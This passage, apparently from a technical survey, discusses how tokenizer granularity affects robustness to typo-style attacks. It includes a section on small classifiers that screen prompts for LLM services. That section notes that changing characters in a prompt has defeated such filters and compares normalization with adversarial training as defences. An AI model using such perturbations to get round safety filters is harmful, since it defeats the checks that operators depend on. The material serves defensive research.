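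Finer units reduce a typo's effect on the input, but they don't limit what an attacker can do with the typo. Reading characters made classifiers more vulnerable in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments but more robust in Liu and colleagues' experiments and in the RETVec tests, so the results depend on the rest of the design and on the attack. Finer units may also help an LLM less than they help BERT. Jain and colleagues found that a subword model learns by itself to tolerate unusual splits, and that it got better at solving programming problems from unusually split prompts as its ordinary performance improved.

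### Small classifiers that screen prompts

Many services run a small classifier over each prompt before the LLM receives it, to catch requests that the service shouldn't answer. The classifier has to be fast, so it is often closer in size to BERT than to the LLM, and it lacks much of the tolerance for altered text that broad pretraining gives. Changing characters in a prompt has defeated such filters. The developer therefore faces almost the original choice between a front end and noise-augmented training, and can either change the classifier's tokenizer and normalize characters or train the classifier on altered text.

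The two measures counter different changes to the text and can be combined, as the experiments with normalizers and retrained detectors of AI-generated text showed. Their drawbacks differ more here than in a benchmark, because nearly all prompts are harmless. Training against Charmer lowered BERT's clean accuracy by about five points. If only one of those points came from the classifier wrongly blocking harmless prompts, the service would refuse about one more legitimate request in every hundred.
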